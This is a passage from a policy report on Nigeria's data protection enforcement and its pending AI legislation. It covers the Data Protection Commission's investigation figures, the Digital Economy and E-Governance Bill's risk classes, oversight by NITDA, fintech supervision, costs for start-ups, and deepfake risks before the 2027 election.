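In August 2025 the commission opened its widest investigation so far, into 1,369 organisations. They included 795 financial institutions, according to Nairametrics' *NDPC launches probe into 1,369 Nigerian companies over data privacy violations* (2025). The organisations had 21 days to prove that they had:

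- filed their 2024 audit return;
- appointed a data protection officer;
- put security measures in place;
- registered with the commission.

This list, from the law firm Jones Day's *Nigeria Launches Investigations into Noncompliance with Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023* (2025), has no question about automated decisions, so a lender could pass even if its software rejected thousands of applicants without human review. TechCabal reports that some of the cases ended in fines and others in an order to fix the problem.

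The table shows how the commission's work has changed, using figures from the Nigeria Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Investigations | Compliance revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 117 | ₦94 million |
| 2023 | 177 | ₦325 million |
| 2024 | 213 | ₦1.5 billion |
| 2025 | 146 | ₦4.99 billion |

Investigations fell by almost a third in 2025, while the commission's revenue more than tripled. The commission may not have done less, because the count probably leaves out most of the 1,369 organisations. The extra money could make it less dependent on other regulators, which would address one of Juma and Faturoti's criticisms. But a regulator funded by fees and fines also has a reason to favour cases that bring in money.

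By February 2026 the commission had concluded 246 investigations, 11 of which had led to major enforcement action. The low share is partly deliberate. The commission describes its approach as "restorative rather than punitive", because many organisations are still learning what the law requires. The Act lets it issue warnings, accept a remedial fee instead of a stricter penalty, and take an organisation's cooperation into account. This leniency is sensible for a small business with a badly written privacy notice, but less so for a bank that has had three years to learn the rules.

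Compliance is still patchy. More than 38,000 organisations have registered as being of major importance, but the number of audit returns fell from 4,691 in 2023–24 to 3,327 in 2024–25. These organisations may not all have to file every year, so the gap between registrations and returns doesn't measure how many broke the law. Government bodies filed only 42 of the 2,224 returns that the commission breaks down by sector, even though President Tinubu issued an order in 2025 for all ministries and agencies to comply.

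The commission reports that many organisations seem to make automated decisions without a human reviewer, which it calls "quite notorious in credit scoring". It also strongly suspects that lenders and others have refused people benefits without telling them the real reason. It found that some organisations skip the privacy impact assessment, a written risk check that the Act requires before high-risk uses of personal data.

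A more detailed directive, in force since 19 September 2025, should help. It includes provisions on AI, a standard form for impact assessments and a simpler complaints process. The commission has also had the Act translated into Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. But a few well-publicised cases against lenders that refuse human review would probably change behaviour more than additional paperwork would.

The IMF therefore understates how much enforcement there is, but its criticism of how the regulator is organised is still fair. Despite the new fines, the commission is not independent and complainants have no firm deadline. It is harder to say whether Kenya is still ahead in 2026, because the comparison relies on old evidence.

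### The bills before the National Assembly

The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill is the most important proposed law for AI. It would also give electronic contracts and records stronger legal standing and require public institutions to digitise their work. Officials and companies discussed it at a public hearing in Abuja in November 2025, according to TechAfrica News (2025).

The bill would sort AI systems by risk. Systems used for high-stakes purposes in finance, public administration and surveillance would need an annual impact assessment (WeeTracker, *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges*, 2026). Techpoint Africa says the high-risk group includes credit scoring, hiring tools and medical diagnosis. Companies could test new systems under supervision (Poddar, *Nigeria set to introduce AI rules to rein in fast-growing digital platforms*, 2026).

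The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) would supervise AI under the bill. It could demand documents, issue directives and block systems that break the rules. The maximum fine would be ₦10 million or 2 percent of a company's annual gross revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. The Data Protection Act uses almost the same formula.

NITDA is an awkward choice because its own centre, NCAIR, helped to develop N-ATLAS. If a hospital used N-ATLAS to help with diagnosis, NITDA would have to judge the model's safety. The civil society group DigiCivic objects that the bill would let NITDA write detailed rules, grant exemptions and police AI without enough outside oversight, and that it does not provide for an independent AI commission or review board.

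IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* describes a separate bill, introduced in 2025, that would create a National Artificial Intelligence Commission to oversee AI development. If the National Assembly passed both bills unchanged, Nigeria could have two agencies in charge of AI, as well as a data protection regulator and the planned AI Trust.

| Law or bill | Main relevance to AI | Supervisor | Latest known stage |
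|---|---|---|---|
| Data Protection Act | human review of important automated decisions | Data Protection Commission | in force since 2023 |
| Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill | risk classes and yearly impact assessments | NITDA | public hearing in November 2025; still awaiting passage in July 2026 |
| National AI Commission Bill | a new body to oversee AI | the new commission | introduced in 2025 |
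| Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill | control of data and payment for it, judging by its title | – | introduced in 2025 |
| Bill on social media offices | offices in Nigeria for foreign platforms | Data Protection Commission, if it amends the Act as proposed | Senate hearing in July 2026 |
| Bill on large fintech companies | closer supervision, with no specific AI rules reported | central bank | passed by the Senate in November 2026 |

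The digital economy bill has already missed its expected dates. In January 2026, reporters expected it to pass by March. In July, THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reported that it was weeks away, but later that month the Senate adjourned until September, according to Ogundapo's *NASS Roundup* (2026). Lawmakers have little time left to pass it before the presidential election due in January 2027.

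Senator Ned Nwoko's bill to amend the Data Protection Act could make the existing law easier to enforce. It would require social media platforms to keep an office in Nigeria, and it won wide support at the Senate hearing, allAfrica reported. A regulator can more easily question and fine a company with staff and assets in the country. Because the bill is about social media, a foreign company that offers only a chatbot might not have to open an office.

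### Banks, fintech companies and the IMF's warnings

Financial regulation could reach some of the companies that use AI most. On 10 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let the Central Bank of Nigeria classify large financial technology companies as systemically important and supervise them more closely. A company is systemically important if its failure could damage the wider financial system. According to allAfrica, the bill would amend the banking law of 2020. It still needs the approval of the House of Representatives and the president's signature.

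Closer supervision could help the central bank notice if a large lender's scoring software was leading to bad loans. It might not protect a borrower whom the software wrongly rejects, since a lender can be financially sound and still treat applicants unfairly. Many of the complaints about harassment involve small lending apps, which would probably not be large enough to count as systemically important.

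Schindler and colleagues recommend that regulators of finance, telecommunications and competition build their own expertise in AI. They are especially worried about fraud, because AI makes convincing scams and fake identities cheap to produce, and widespread fraud could undermine trust in digital payments. They suggest updating the rules against money laundering, monitoring transactions more closely and protecting digital identities.

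The IMF's 2026 review of Nigeria's economy also lists cyberattacks, technical failures and misuse of AI as risks, allAfrica reported. In the press release and Board's assessment at the front of the review, *Nigeria 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), the main risks are fuel and food prices and the security situation, and AI doesn't come up. The directors ask for tighter supervision of crypto-assets.

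The same report classes Nigeria as a fragile and conflict-affected state that "struggles with capacity constraints". These constraints are a problem for any plan to regulate AI, because skilled investigators are scarce and regulators would compete with banks and technology companies for them.

### Would early rules hurt young companies?

Tijani says the digital economy bill will "unlock the private sector's potential" and help Nigeria become a trillion-dollar economy, according to NALTF, the National Assembly's library fund. Schindler and colleagues argue that people may avoid AI if they don't trust companies and governments with their data. DigiCivic also wants rules, but with stronger checks on the agency that enforces them.

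Techpoint Africa is more concerned about the cost to start-ups. It argues that the most exposed companies are those that don't think of themselves as AI companies. For example, a small recruitment firm that adds another company's AI tool to sort applications could fall into the high-risk group from the first day.

The fines could hurt small companies most. The maximum is ₦10 million for a start-up with annual revenue of ₦50 million, which is 20 percent of its revenue, compared with 2 percent for any company with revenue above ₦500 million. NITDA could impose less than the maximum, but a start-up looking for investors would have to explain the risk to them.

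The new bill could also make companies do the same work twice. A credit-scoring company may already need a privacy impact assessment under the Data Protection Act, and the bill would add a yearly AI assessment for a different agency. Juma and Faturoti warn that small businesses may not be able to afford much compliance work, and that overlapping regulators create uncertainty. The agencies could reduce the burden by accepting a single assessment that covers both privacy and safety.

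Schindler and colleagues favour strict rules for AI that affects people's rights or access to essential services, and light rules for everyday office tools. The bill broadly follows this approach. Its high-risk group includes uses such as medical diagnosis, where mistakes can do serious harm whatever the size of the company responsible.

The better argument for going slowly is that Nigeria doesn't yet enforce the AI rule it has. A second law would do little for borrowers if lenders could ignore it as easily as they ignore section 37. But the commission's existing powers mainly cover how organisations handle personal data, not whether an AI tool gives good advice. NITDA's power to block unsafe systems would fill that gap if the agency had the staff to test them.

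### AI and the 2027 election

Schindler and colleagues warn that AI makes deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) cheaper to produce, and that these can threaten elections. The Data Protection Commission reports that AI is making stolen identities harder to tell from real ones, and that detailed profiling could be used to manipulate large numbers of people politically.

If the digital economy bill doesn't pass before the presidential election in January 2027, its AI rules will come too late for the campaign. The Data Protection Act could still apply to a party that targeted people using their personal data without a legal basis. It might also apply to a fake recording of a candidate's voice, though it was not written to address deepfakes.

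In either case, the commission would probably act too slowly to affect the result. Even if it met the parties on the day it received a complaint in mid-December, its 45 days to decide would run until the end of January.
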